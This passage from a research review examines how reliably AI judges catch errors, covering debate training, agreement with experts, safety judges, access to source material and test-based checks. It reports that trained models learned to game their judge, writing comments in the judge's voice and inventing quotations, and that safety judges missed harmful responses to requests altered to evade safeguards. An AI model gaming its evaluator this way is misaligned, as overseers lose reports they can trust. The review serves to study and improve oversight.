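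A critic can only object to errors it has found. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the same model served as proposer and critic, and the critic endorsed many of the proposer's mistakes. The Gemini critic accepted 22% of wrong answers, the larger Qwen critic 27% and the Opus critic 51%. After the debate, the corresponding judges accepted 22%, 33% and 47% (all figures calculated from the paper's tables). The judges thus accepted wrong answers about as often as the critics did, as one would expect if judges mostly adopt the critic's view.

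Some of these misses may be chance errors that a second critic would correct. Others are probably shared blind spots, because 85% to 100% of the reviewed cases in which a critic endorsed a wrong answer involved frame inheritance. More rounds between the same two debaters would not help with those. A critic from another model family might, but the debaters and judge came from the same family in every pairing, so the experiments can't show how much difference that would make.

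A critic who is required to object will always give the judge a case against the answer, but that case may not concern the real error. If both debaters misread the relapse table, the critic would probably attack the sample size or the immune mechanism instead. The judge could then reject the summary for a bad reason, and might reject a correct summary on the same grounds.

### Training with debate

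Most of these experiments measure the judge's verdict on a fixed answer. The original proposal was to train models by debate, so that a proposer learns to give answers that survive criticism. An early attempt, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after debaters trained against copies of themselves.

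Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the effect of debate training on the answers themselves. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received one minus that share.

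The baseline model soon learned to exploit the judge by writing comments in the judge's voice, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

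Debate training taught the critic to attack nearly everything, although its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won on almost all problems by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer. They expect that critics will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer reply to the critic then improved the judge's verdicts and the final accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which the proposer's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

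Replies were useful in this setting, although rebuttals added nothing to verdicts on fixed answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got mixed results in 2026 with a substitute for training that needs less compute. The method samples many solutions and favours those the judge rates highly. On 28 questions, adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. A rebuttal round improved accuracy further on code and logic puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Selecting the most persuasive critiques made no measurable difference, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that critics had to train alongside the proposer. The two results may not conflict, because Arcadia's samples were small and its selection was much weaker than full training.

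All of this work used problems with checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues consider whether the results transfer to other domains the most critical open question, since a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one when it cannot check the answer by calculation. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to measure, on a labelled sample of their own task, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. For medical summaries or research plans, experts would have to label the sample.

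## Judges compared with human experts on real outputs

When a task has no answer key, researchers can ask experts to grade real model outputs and compare a judge's verdicts with theirs. Unlike in the peer-review tests, the errors are the models' own rather than inserted by researchers, so the mix of errors and how hard they are to detect match what a judge would encounter in use.

Researchers who use real outputs cannot control the type of error. An expert's low grade may reflect a reversed finding, an omission, an invented reason or several faults at once. Asking people to sort the errors only partly solves this. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test built on riddles from many communities, annotators mostly agreed on whether an answer was right, but their kappa for 13 types of error was only 0.31 to 0.41.

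The labels can also be wrong, or at least disputed. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average. A judge that disagrees with one expert may therefore agree with another.

### How much agreement is chance

Two raters who both accept most outputs will often agree by chance. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge accepted 62.1% of the answers and the raters accepted 72.0%. If each had accepted answers at random at those rates, both would have accepted 44.7% of them (0.621 × 0.720). The last column of the table shows the same calculation for every combination of verdicts.

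| Verdicts | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 61.2% | 44.7% |
| Both reject | 27.1% | 10.6% |
| Judge accepts, raters reject | 0.9% | 17.4% |
| Judge rejects, raters accept | 10.8% | 27.3% |
| Total agreement | 88.3% | 55.3% |

Kappa is therefore (88.3 − 55.3) / (100 − 55.3), or 0.74. The judge was stricter than the raters. It accepted 3% of the answers they rejected and rejected 15% of those they accepted, including some that were correct but lacked detail. The raters were two of the researchers, not independent legal experts, but they had the official answers and the relevant documents.

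A judge with a similar level of agreement can have the opposite bias. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which used Brazilian university entrance questions, a judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89.5% of the marks, with a kappa of 0.69. Its main error was accepting what the reviewer rejected. Neither raw agreement nor kappa shows the direction of the bias, so a study needs to report all four combinations of judge and human verdicts.

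Kappa also depends on the share of outputs that are right. If 95% of the legal answers had been right and the judge had kept the same error rates, its kappa would have fallen from 0.74 to 0.35. A low kappa can therefore result from either a poor judge or a shortage of wrong answers.

Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges from nine providers. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where experts had chosen the better of two answers or declared a tie. They also used 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and 350 pairs from JudgeBench, labelled for objective correctness. The table shows results for five of the judges.

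| Judge | MT-Bench, raw | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, raw | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, raw | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 | 95.6% | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 | 94.3% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 | 94.0% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 | 89.2% | 0.77 |
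| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 0.29 | 82.9% | 0.62 |

Across all 21 judges, raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by an average of 38.6 points. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third, but chance alone cannot explain it. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, whereas a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to only 65% agreement. Probably only the raw figure leaves out ties, in which case ties account for about 20 points of the gap and chance for about 17. RewardBench is a cleaner example because every pair has a preferred answer. With chance at 50%, Llama's raw agreement of 89.2% gives a kappa of 0.78, close to the reported 0.77.

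JudgeBench is the most relevant of the three to detecting errors because its labels record correctness. Llama ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so a judge can match people's preferences well and still be poor at recognising the right answer. Repeating a judgement would not necessarily expose such a weakness. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time on MT-Bench, yet its choices were 19 points away from an even split between the two positions.

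The labels do not record what was wrong with an answer, so the study cannot separate reversed or rationalised outputs from other errors. The judges also saw the better answer, which makes plausible errors easier to recognise. However, Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning in the models that have it, and some of these judges might do better with full reasoning.

### Fluent rulings that failed an examination

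Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts. Its 2025 entrance examination gave candidates a case and two hours to write a ruling. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models write rulings under the same time limit, with access to a searchable collection of laws and earlier decisions. The official committee and GPT-4o each marked the models' rulings, and GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and an answer key.

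| Ruling written by | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Legal provisions (of 30), committee | Legal provisions, GPT-4o | Facts (of 30), committee | Facts, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 27 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 4 | 25 |

The pass mark was 50 out of 100. The committee failed all three rulings, while GPT-4o scored all three well above it. The committee's scores for the best and worst rulings differed by 29 points, and GPT-4o's differed by five. Their scores were closest on style and language, where GPT-4o gave each ruling eight points out of ten and the committee gave seven, seven and three.

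The committee itself at first took GPT-4.1's ruling for professional work, but on a closer reading found that it addressed a legal problem absent from the case and cited barely relevant earlier decisions. Claude's decision was largely correct, but its ruling misapplied some provisions, cited others that do not exist and contradicted itself.

Claude's ruling comes closest to a rationalised output, because the decision was mostly right but the stated reasons did not justify it. The committee could not tell whether the model had composed those reasons after deciding. The marks also combine many faults, so they don't separately measure detection of reversed or rationalised reasoning. However, a judge with an answer key gave nearly full marks for legal reasoning that experts considered worthless.

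Three rulings are a very small sample, and the committee knew that models had written them. Its members said that knowing this made no difference because the texts were so much worse than the candidates'. Bias could have lowered some marks, but it cannot explain the citations of non-existent law. The choice of judge model probably matters more. GPT-4o had a kappa of only 0.31 on JudgeBench, so a stronger model might have graded the rulings more accurately.

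### Proofs of false statements

Rationalised reasoning is easier to identify when a producer tries to prove something false, since every such proof must contain a fault. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of judges on university-level mathematics, describes an abstract algebra problem that asks for a proof of a false statement. Human evaluators gave the attempted proofs zero because none of them identified the statement as false. GPT-5.2 Pro, acting as judge, gave one of them 0.9 out of 1 and called the argument sound and well structured.

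Judges also penalised solvers who noticed such a mistake. Another problem asked for a proof that two conditions on a network were equivalent, although one did not imply the other. Advanced models gave a counterexample, and the judges deducted marks because the problem asked for a proof. In one verdict, the judge acknowledged that the solver's insight was better than the problem statement. These cases isolate the error well but do not show how often it occurs.

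Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, measured how often judges accept bad proofs of any kind. Three inexpensive models marked 1,000 proofs using a correct proof and a marking guide. When a proof needed all three votes to pass, human graders had still failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. A majority vote accepted more of the valid proofs, up to 91.2%, but human graders had failed a larger share of the proofs it accepted. The pass or fail labels do not separate invented reasoning from gaps or calculation mistakes.

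### Missed errors in healthcare

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviews 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Thirteen of the studies it compares reported raw agreement with experts, which ranged from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%. Ten reported kappa, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 with a median of 0.78. These figures depend on how researchers combine the experts' opinions. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

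The review warns that a GPT judge may give high scores to clinical text from a GPT producer because neither recognises certain errors. This risk matters in practice because OpenAI models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies. However, the review bases the warning on earlier work and does not report how often judges miss errors from producers in the same family. Direct tests of models' errors support the general concern, but they also found that models from different families share some errors.

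*CulturalRiddles* measured the effect of shared errors on real answers, though not in medicine. Its individual judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.81, but the judges shared about two thirds of their errors. They jointly accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers and 6.9% of the GPT-5.5 answers that people had rejected.

Other healthcare judges missed errors in the diagnosis codes that models assigned to medical records, because they confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled conditions from the patient's past. This made the coding models look more accurate than they were. Recording a past illness as a current one would be a reversed output, but the review does not count such cases separately. In another study, a judge based on GPT-4o changed the matching problem instead of assessing how well items had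 been matched.

The review reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on original material and 0.24 on altered versions. The review does not specify how many alterations reversed a meaning, so the drop shows a weakness with altered medical content in general. The review also found that judges sometimes rewarded fluent writing despite factual errors. On clinical summaries, some judges tracked expert opinion less closely than BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference text.

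### Safety judges and 6,642 human labels

Safety judges decide whether a model has complied with a harmful request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on responses from four open models to 100 harmful requests. Many of the requests had been altered to get past the models' safeguards. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label another 4,272. In a check of 90 labels, 95% were correct about whether the response was harmful.

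The paper counts harmful responses as positives, but in this report a positive is a response that the safety judge accepts as harmless. A harmless response that the judge flags is therefore a false negative.

On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption. Guessing would give 50%. Changing the cutoff score would not have helped much. On one model's responses, the AUC of the judge JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on how the researchers altered the requests.

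For several types of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but contradicted the human labels. On responses that all the other judges had misclassified, the accuracy of three judges fell from 51–59% to 17–30%, which suggests a substantial shared blind spot.

The near-chance accuracy applies only to responses that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful, because people labelled no others. This filter removed most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. The paper's counts imply that 78% of the flagged responses were harmless, although the paper prints the harmless and harmful percentages the other way round. The four judges are also older, specialised models, so a current general-purpose model might perform better.

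The labels record whether a model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked, so the data cannot be used to test whether a judge would notice a reversed instruction or an invented justification. They do show that judges that agreed well with people in earlier validation tests can fail together on less familiar text.

### Where judges match experts

Judges do much better when the question is narrow and they have reliable material to compare with the answer. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether reported software flaws matched known vulnerabilities. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 reports without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. The judge had wrongly rejected the other two. The researchers then checked every report the judge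 accepted in the full evaluation and found one mistake. They did not classify the incorrect reports by type of error, so the result covers false matches in general.

A judge can also do well on long legal arguments. Nagl and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini a reference solution and ten marking criteria for German law cases. They compared its marks with three blind human reviews of each of 45 solutions, a third of them written by models. The judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the human grades, and its kappa was 0.60. Two of the six judges they tested met a standard for replacing a single human reviewer, but only on solutions written by people.

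The German marking scheme could partly separate rationalised reasoning from other errors because it scores the result separately from how the law is applied to the facts. A correct result with poor reasoning would get a high mark for the result and a low mark for the application. Those marks would identify reasoning that does not support the result, but they could not show how the producer reached that result.

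## What changes when the judge sees the source

The judges that came closest to experts had reliable material to compare with the output, such as a reference solution or a list of known vulnerabilities. Comparing studies can't show how much this material contributed, because the tasks and judges also differed. Kumar and colleagues measured its effect directly by keeping the judge model and its instructions fixed and varying only the material it saw. They used seven public data sets that had known errors or an automatic way to find them.

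One example comes from an assistant that looks up passages before it answers. A user asked what a second storey typically costs, and the assistant replied that it could not determine the price from the passages. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs, because admitting that information is missing is usually good practice. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, since one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The reply is a reversed output because it denies that the passages give a price.

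### How much the source adds

Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose list prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17. One test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracy rose from between 0.565 and 0.587, barely better than guessing, to between 0.775 and 0.795 when they were given the document.

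When Gemini 2.5 Flash could see the source document, it rejected 15% of supported claims, down from 43% without it. It still accepted about 26% of unsupported claims, down from about 42%. These last two figures are inferred from its balanced accuracy.

In a second test, the judges quoted the faulty parts of answers in which people had already marked the errors. The best judge without the source, Claude Opus 4.8, had an F1 of 0.217, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.336 with the source. The main problem for judges without the source was false alarms. They marked 73% to 80% of the text in error-free answers as wrong. A more capable judge did not make up for the missing source, which is consistent with the data-processing inequality, but three models are too few to establish a ceiling.

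Adding a detector for contradictions within the answer did not help either. The share of errors the blind judge found fell from 65% to 30%. The errors contradicted the source but not the rest of the answer.

This study calls for caution, partly because Kumar and colleagues work for Hosho, a company in this business, and so have a commercial interest in how people design judges. Of the 81 predictions they recorded before the experiments and then tested, only 32 met the bar they had set, though 50 went in the expected direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm the dates. Many of the failed predictions used information theory to estimate the size of an effect. The predicted gap between blind and informed judges did appear in both tests above.

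Some of the other results depend on a small model that decided whether a judge's complaint matched a marked error. On one set of answers, giving the judge the source raised the measured share of errors found by 26 percentage points with this method, but lowered it by 3 points with a stricter one. The two tests above did not use this model.

### Which material to show

Giving the judge more context does not always help. For news summaries, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the original article, a correct human-written summary, both, or neither. The table shows their error rates, converted to the terms used here, and the precision for rejected sentences.

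| Material beside the summary | False positives | False negatives | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 80% | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| Article | 16% | 31% | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Reference summary | 5% | 85% | 0.552 | 0.535 |
| Article and reference summary | 7% | 70% | 0.618 | 0.579 |

Showing the judge the article raised precision by 19.5 points, but adding the reference summary removed 16 of them. This is probably because the reference is only one of many good summaries. If it omits a fact that the summary under review includes, the judge may reject that fact as unsupported even though it is in the article.

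References worked well for questions with a single right answer. On one such set, balanced accuracy was 0.645 when the judge saw only the question and answer, 0.852 with the relevant source text and 0.919 with the reference answer. For the drug trial, a reference stating that relapse fell should help a judge check the direction. But a reference summary that focused on side effects might lead the judge to reject a correct sentence about relapse.

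Without a source, the judge made 12.4 mistaken complaints per error-free answer. Showing it the right passages reduced this to 7.5, while showing it passages retrieved for a different question raised it to 20.9.

The judge needed only a small part of the right source. On 166 answers, seeing just the three source sentences closest to each claim, or 11% of the source, preserved 98% of its recall on marked errors (0.908 against 0.927 with the full source). Mistaken complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Selecting sentences this way should work well for reversed outputs, because the sentence that contradicts a claim about relapse will usually mention relapse too. It would help less with omissions, which leave no claim to match against the source.

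Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint reduced mistaken complaints to 2.88, while the judge still found almost as many errors. Asking the judge to restate the source first made it less accurate, even though most restatements were faithful. On long documents, seeing the source raised judges' balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

### Checking entailment with a smaller model

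A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. Small models trained only to recognise this relation are cheaper than a general-purpose judge and do not write explanations that could mislead anyone. Kumar and colleagues built a checker from one of them in three steps:

1. Treat the sentences of the source, the claims in the answer and the requirements of the task as points in a graph.
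2. Use the entailment model to link them, for example where a sentence supports a claim or conflicts with it.
3. Search the graph for patterns that indicate an error, such as a claim with no support, and list the evidence behind each one.

On 390 answers based on retrieved material, the graph found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the informed language model. It produced 5.6 false positives per error-free answer, and the language model produced 7.5. The graph structure was important, because the same entailment model found only 64% of the errors when it just compared pairs of texts.

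The graph failed on summaries that paraphrase their source. It rejected 96% of the faulty ones but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. It tended to treat any rewording as unsupported. A checker like this would probably reject the reversed relapse summary, but it might also reject a correct one that said "one in five" where the trial report gave 20%.

Checkers that see the same source can also disagree about what it supports. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compared three checkers, including an entailment model, on 300 sentences with citations. They mostly agreed on which citations were sound, but when one checker flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. The estimated share of unsupported citations in the same outputs was about 3% at the low end and 14% to 18% at the high end, depending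 on the checker.

### Revising an answer on a blind judge's reports

Many systems return the judge's complaints to the producer and ask it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tested this with instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as the length of the answer or the words it must contain:

1. A small producer, either Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 14B, wrote an answer, and the program found which requirements it met.
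2. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the faults it saw in the answer. The blind judge saw only the answer, while the informed judge also saw the instruction.
3. The producer, which still had the instruction, revised its answer using the list.
4. The program checked the requirements again.

In one comparison the producer was told only to revise, and in another the program itself gave it a true list of the failed requirements. The researchers repeated the experiment with factual questions and school mathematics problems, where the final check compared the answer with a known one.

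| Stage or feedback | Requirements met | Factual answers right | Mathematics solutions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Instruction to revise only | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| True report from the check | 90% | 81% | 91% |

With the blind judge's reports, the producer fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 that it had already met. Without a report, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The reports therefore led it to damage correct work without helping it fix more faults. If the instruction asks for an answer entirely in lower case, for example, a judge that doesn't know this may flag the missing capitals, and the producer breaks the requirement by adding them. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the other 146 were side effects of edits made for other reasons.

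The damage also grew with each round of blind feedback. On a subset of 300 answers, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. Acting on only the most serious complaint reduced the damage by about 60%.

A judge would normally see the user's request, so hiding it is an unusually severe test. The researchers therefore ran a milder test in which the judge saw the request but not the detailed requirements, as if a company had put those in instructions the judge couldn't see. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

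Instruction following was the only task on which blind reports did worse than a bare instruction to revise. The two had about the same effect on factual questions, and the bare instruction did far more damage on mathematics. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a producer can reread an instruction to check that it has met each requirement, but has nothing new to consult once it has finished a calculation. Being told to revise may then prompt it to change a right answer.

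Seeing the source did not make every judge's feedback reliably useful. Feedback from the informed Gemini judge did little better than the bare instruction on the first task and slightly lowered the score on mathematics. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, informed feedback raised scores on all three tasks, by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, but blind feedback again lowered all three.

Even the true list raised the share of requirements met only to 90%, probably partly because the producers did not make full use of it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models complete and correct lists of their remaining faults over up to eight revisions, on tasks with constraints such as exact word counts and required words. On average, Llama 3.1 8B satisfied every constraint in 75.8% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 43.2%, compared with 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A stronger producer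 might therefore have made better use of the true list. It might also have ignored more of the blind judge's mistaken complaints, but Kumar and colleagues did not test one.

A judge that cannot see the source could cause reversed outputs through its feedback, as well as miss them. If a producer correctly wrote that relapse fell, the judge might object that the drug suppresses the cells that hold the disease in check. The producer could then change "fell" to "rose", and the judge would approve the new version.

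### When the reference contradicts the judge's belief

An informed judge's own knowledge may also conflict with the material it receives. On one set of factual questions, Kumar and colleagues found that a blind judge did better when it didn't see the question (balanced accuracy of 0.790 versus 0.645). They suggest that seeing the question led the judge to recall its own answer and reject any other, though the two prompts also differed in wording.

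Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created such conflicts by replacing the correct reference answers to questions with false ones. Some replacements were plausible mistakes, while others were answers of the same type taken at random from other questions. They told 13 judges to grade responses against the references provided. For each question, the judges graded one response that repeated the false reference and one that gave the original answer. The instructions required them to accept the first and reject the second.

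The table gives the judges' errors on science questions, measured against the reference they received.

| Judge | Plausible replacement: accepted the original answer | Plausible replacement: rejected the matching answer | Random replacement: accepted the original answer | Random replacement: rejected the matching answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 5.8% | 2.8% | 25.4% | 5.6% |
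| GPT-4o | 6.3% | 39.5% | 14.5% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.5% | 5.9% | 57.9% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.2% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 52.9% |

Most of the judges often followed their own beliefs instead of the reference. Some accepted answers they believed even when the reference contradicted them, while GPT-4o mainly made the opposite error, rejecting answers it disbelieved even when they matched the reference. Not all the wrong acceptances came from belief, since Qwen2.5 72B also accepted 30.6% of the plausible wrong answers when it had the correct reference. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B were much more reliable.

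The conflict was worse when the false reference named a famous person, and worse for stable facts than for facts that change quickly. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy on randomly replaced science answers from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points. In one case, the question was about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* and the false reference was the actor Bing Russell. The judge's explanation gave Shere Khan as the answer, and the judge marked the response that matched the reference as wrong.

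That judge did not follow its instructions, but its answer about the book was correct. A judge that detects mistakes in a data set's reference answers could be useful. The more serious danger is that a judge rejects a correct reference answer because it has learned something false.

Lee and colleagues came closest to testing this, using questions that each judge had answered wrongly. They compared the judge's grading against the true reference with its grading against its own wrong answer, and found almost the same accuracy. They take this as evidence that judges can follow a reference that agrees with them. But the result also implies that the judges followed a true reference about equally well when it contradicted their own answer. This is reassuring, though some of the wrong answers were probably weak guesses, and others were close to the reference, such as "secularism" where the reference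 was "separationism".

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found similar resistance in the 13 safety judges they tested. The judges could learn from new information, but they were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety differed from their existing view.

### When the judge trusts the record too much

Judges can also make the opposite mistake of trusting supplied material over what they could work out themselves. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four judges whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, and in some conditions they also saw a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, they caught nearly every outdated citation.

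The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
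| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Although the line "no replacement recorded" was true, all four judges caught fewer errors when they saw it than when they saw no record. A warning helped three judges recover most of the catches they had lost, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of 48 valid citations with the warning, compared with none without it. Shah and colleagues conclude that the warning probably made the judges return to the texts rather than weigh the record against them case by case.

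These results can be reconciled with those of Lee and colleagues if the judges in both studies followed whichever source they trusted more. A judge that remembers a famous fact has a strong reason to doubt a reference that contradicts it, but a weaker reason when it has to infer from two abstracts that one document replaced the other. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

### Reversed outputs that match a misconception

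Suppose the trial found that a drug lowers relapse, but most articles about that type of drug say it raises relapse. If the producer learned from those articles and reverses the finding in its summary, a judge that learned from the same articles and cannot see the source will probably accept the summary.

A judge given a one-line reference stating that relapse fell could still treat the reference as a mistake and accept the reversed summary, or reject a correct summary of the same trial. Nobody has measured how often this happens with firmly held misconceptions, and the risk is probably greater for older judge models that don't reason before answering.

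A judge that saw the relevant rows of the results table, with the column headings and patient counts, would have more reason to doubt its belief than one that saw only the answer, especially if it had to quote both relapse rates before giving a verdict. A program that compares the two rates would not rely on such a belief.

Developers can test whether a judge relies on memory instead of the source by using real results that surprised experts. They can pair each original source with a correct summary and a reversed one that fits what experts previously believed. A test set of mostly expected results would not reveal this weakness, because a judge that ignored the source would still score well.

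## Tests, proof checkers, lookups and users as outside checks

A program that compares a trial's two relapse rates gives the same result however convincing the summary is. Other external demands work in the same way, and setting one up takes four steps:

1. State what the output must do, without relying on the producer's description of it.
2. Turn that statement into a check that the producer cannot write or edit.
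3. Run the check on the output itself.
4. Let the result decide, even if the producer's explanation looks right.

Suppose a producer writes a function to list patients by date of relapse, earliest first. It describes this order above the code and adds a comment explaining that the comparison moves earlier dates to the front, but the comparison is reversed and puts the latest date first. A judge could find the error by tracing the comparison, but it might instead recognise a familiar kind of sort and trust the comment.

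The function must meet two requirements. No date in the result may be later than the one after it, and the result must contain exactly the patients in the input. Given relapses in March, January and February, the function returns March, February, January, so the check fails at the first pair. The second requirement is needed because a function that returned an empty list would meet the first.

One test is enough here because the function fails on every list with two different dates. Rarer faults need more tests. If a fault appears on 5% of inputs and the tester draws inputs at random, 60 tests all miss it with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Bringing this below 1% takes 90 tests. If the fault appears on only 1% of inputs, 60 tests miss it 55% of the time. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the function fails only when a date is missing and no test has a missing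 date, thousands of passes are no evidence about that case.

The test ignores the comment altogether. If the function sorted correctly but the comment gave a false reason, it would still pass.

### Model reviewers and tests on the same code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether programs met written requirements, without letting them run anything. The models rejected many programs labelled as correct, and rejected more of them when they also had to explain each rejection and fix the code. Nearly half of the reasons they gave for these rejections were alleged logic errors, often without an input that would reveal the error. Another 14% were based on requirements that did not exist.

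Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and found that some of its tests had never run. The released code for the largest of the three problem sets defined its checks but never called them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 labelled as buggy. When Farrag called the checks, none of the buggy programs passed, and 26 of the 533 entries labelled as correct failed.

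Farrag then removed programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests, and searched for inputs on which the rest failed. Of the 424 programs that were labelled correct and passed the stronger tests, 79 failed on valid inputs. The table shows how the reviewers' measured errors changed. Farrag calculated the averages in the first row from Jin and Chen's results.

| Reviewers and labels | False negatives, verdict only | False negatives, with explanation and fix | False positives, verdict only | False positives, with explanation and fix |
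|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Farrag's six models, after stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Farrag's six models, after the search for failing inputs | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The difference between the first two rows reflects newer models and a different set-up. The later drops mainly reflect better labels, although the last two rows also include Java programs. The last row may make the reviewers look better than they are, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs they had rejected. Even so, a systematic check of rejected programs confirmed 39 defects that the tests had missed, and a reviewer had already named the defect in 29 of those cases.

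Asking for explanations and fixes still leads to the rejection of some correct code. Even at the rates in the last row, if one program in ten were buggy, about 35% of the rejected programs would be correct.

A rejection is most useful when it names an input that someone can test. In Farrag's study, Claude Haiku rejected a function for finding the greatest common divisor by showing that the call for 35 and 21 leads to a call for 14 and 21, which then repeats itself. Running the function once would confirm this. Jin and Chen's filter automates a similar check by running both the original program and the reviewer's proposed fix. It overturns the rejection if the two behave alike or only the fix fails. In Farrag's replication, the filter overturned 62 of 195 rejections of supposedly correct Python programs, while false positives rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

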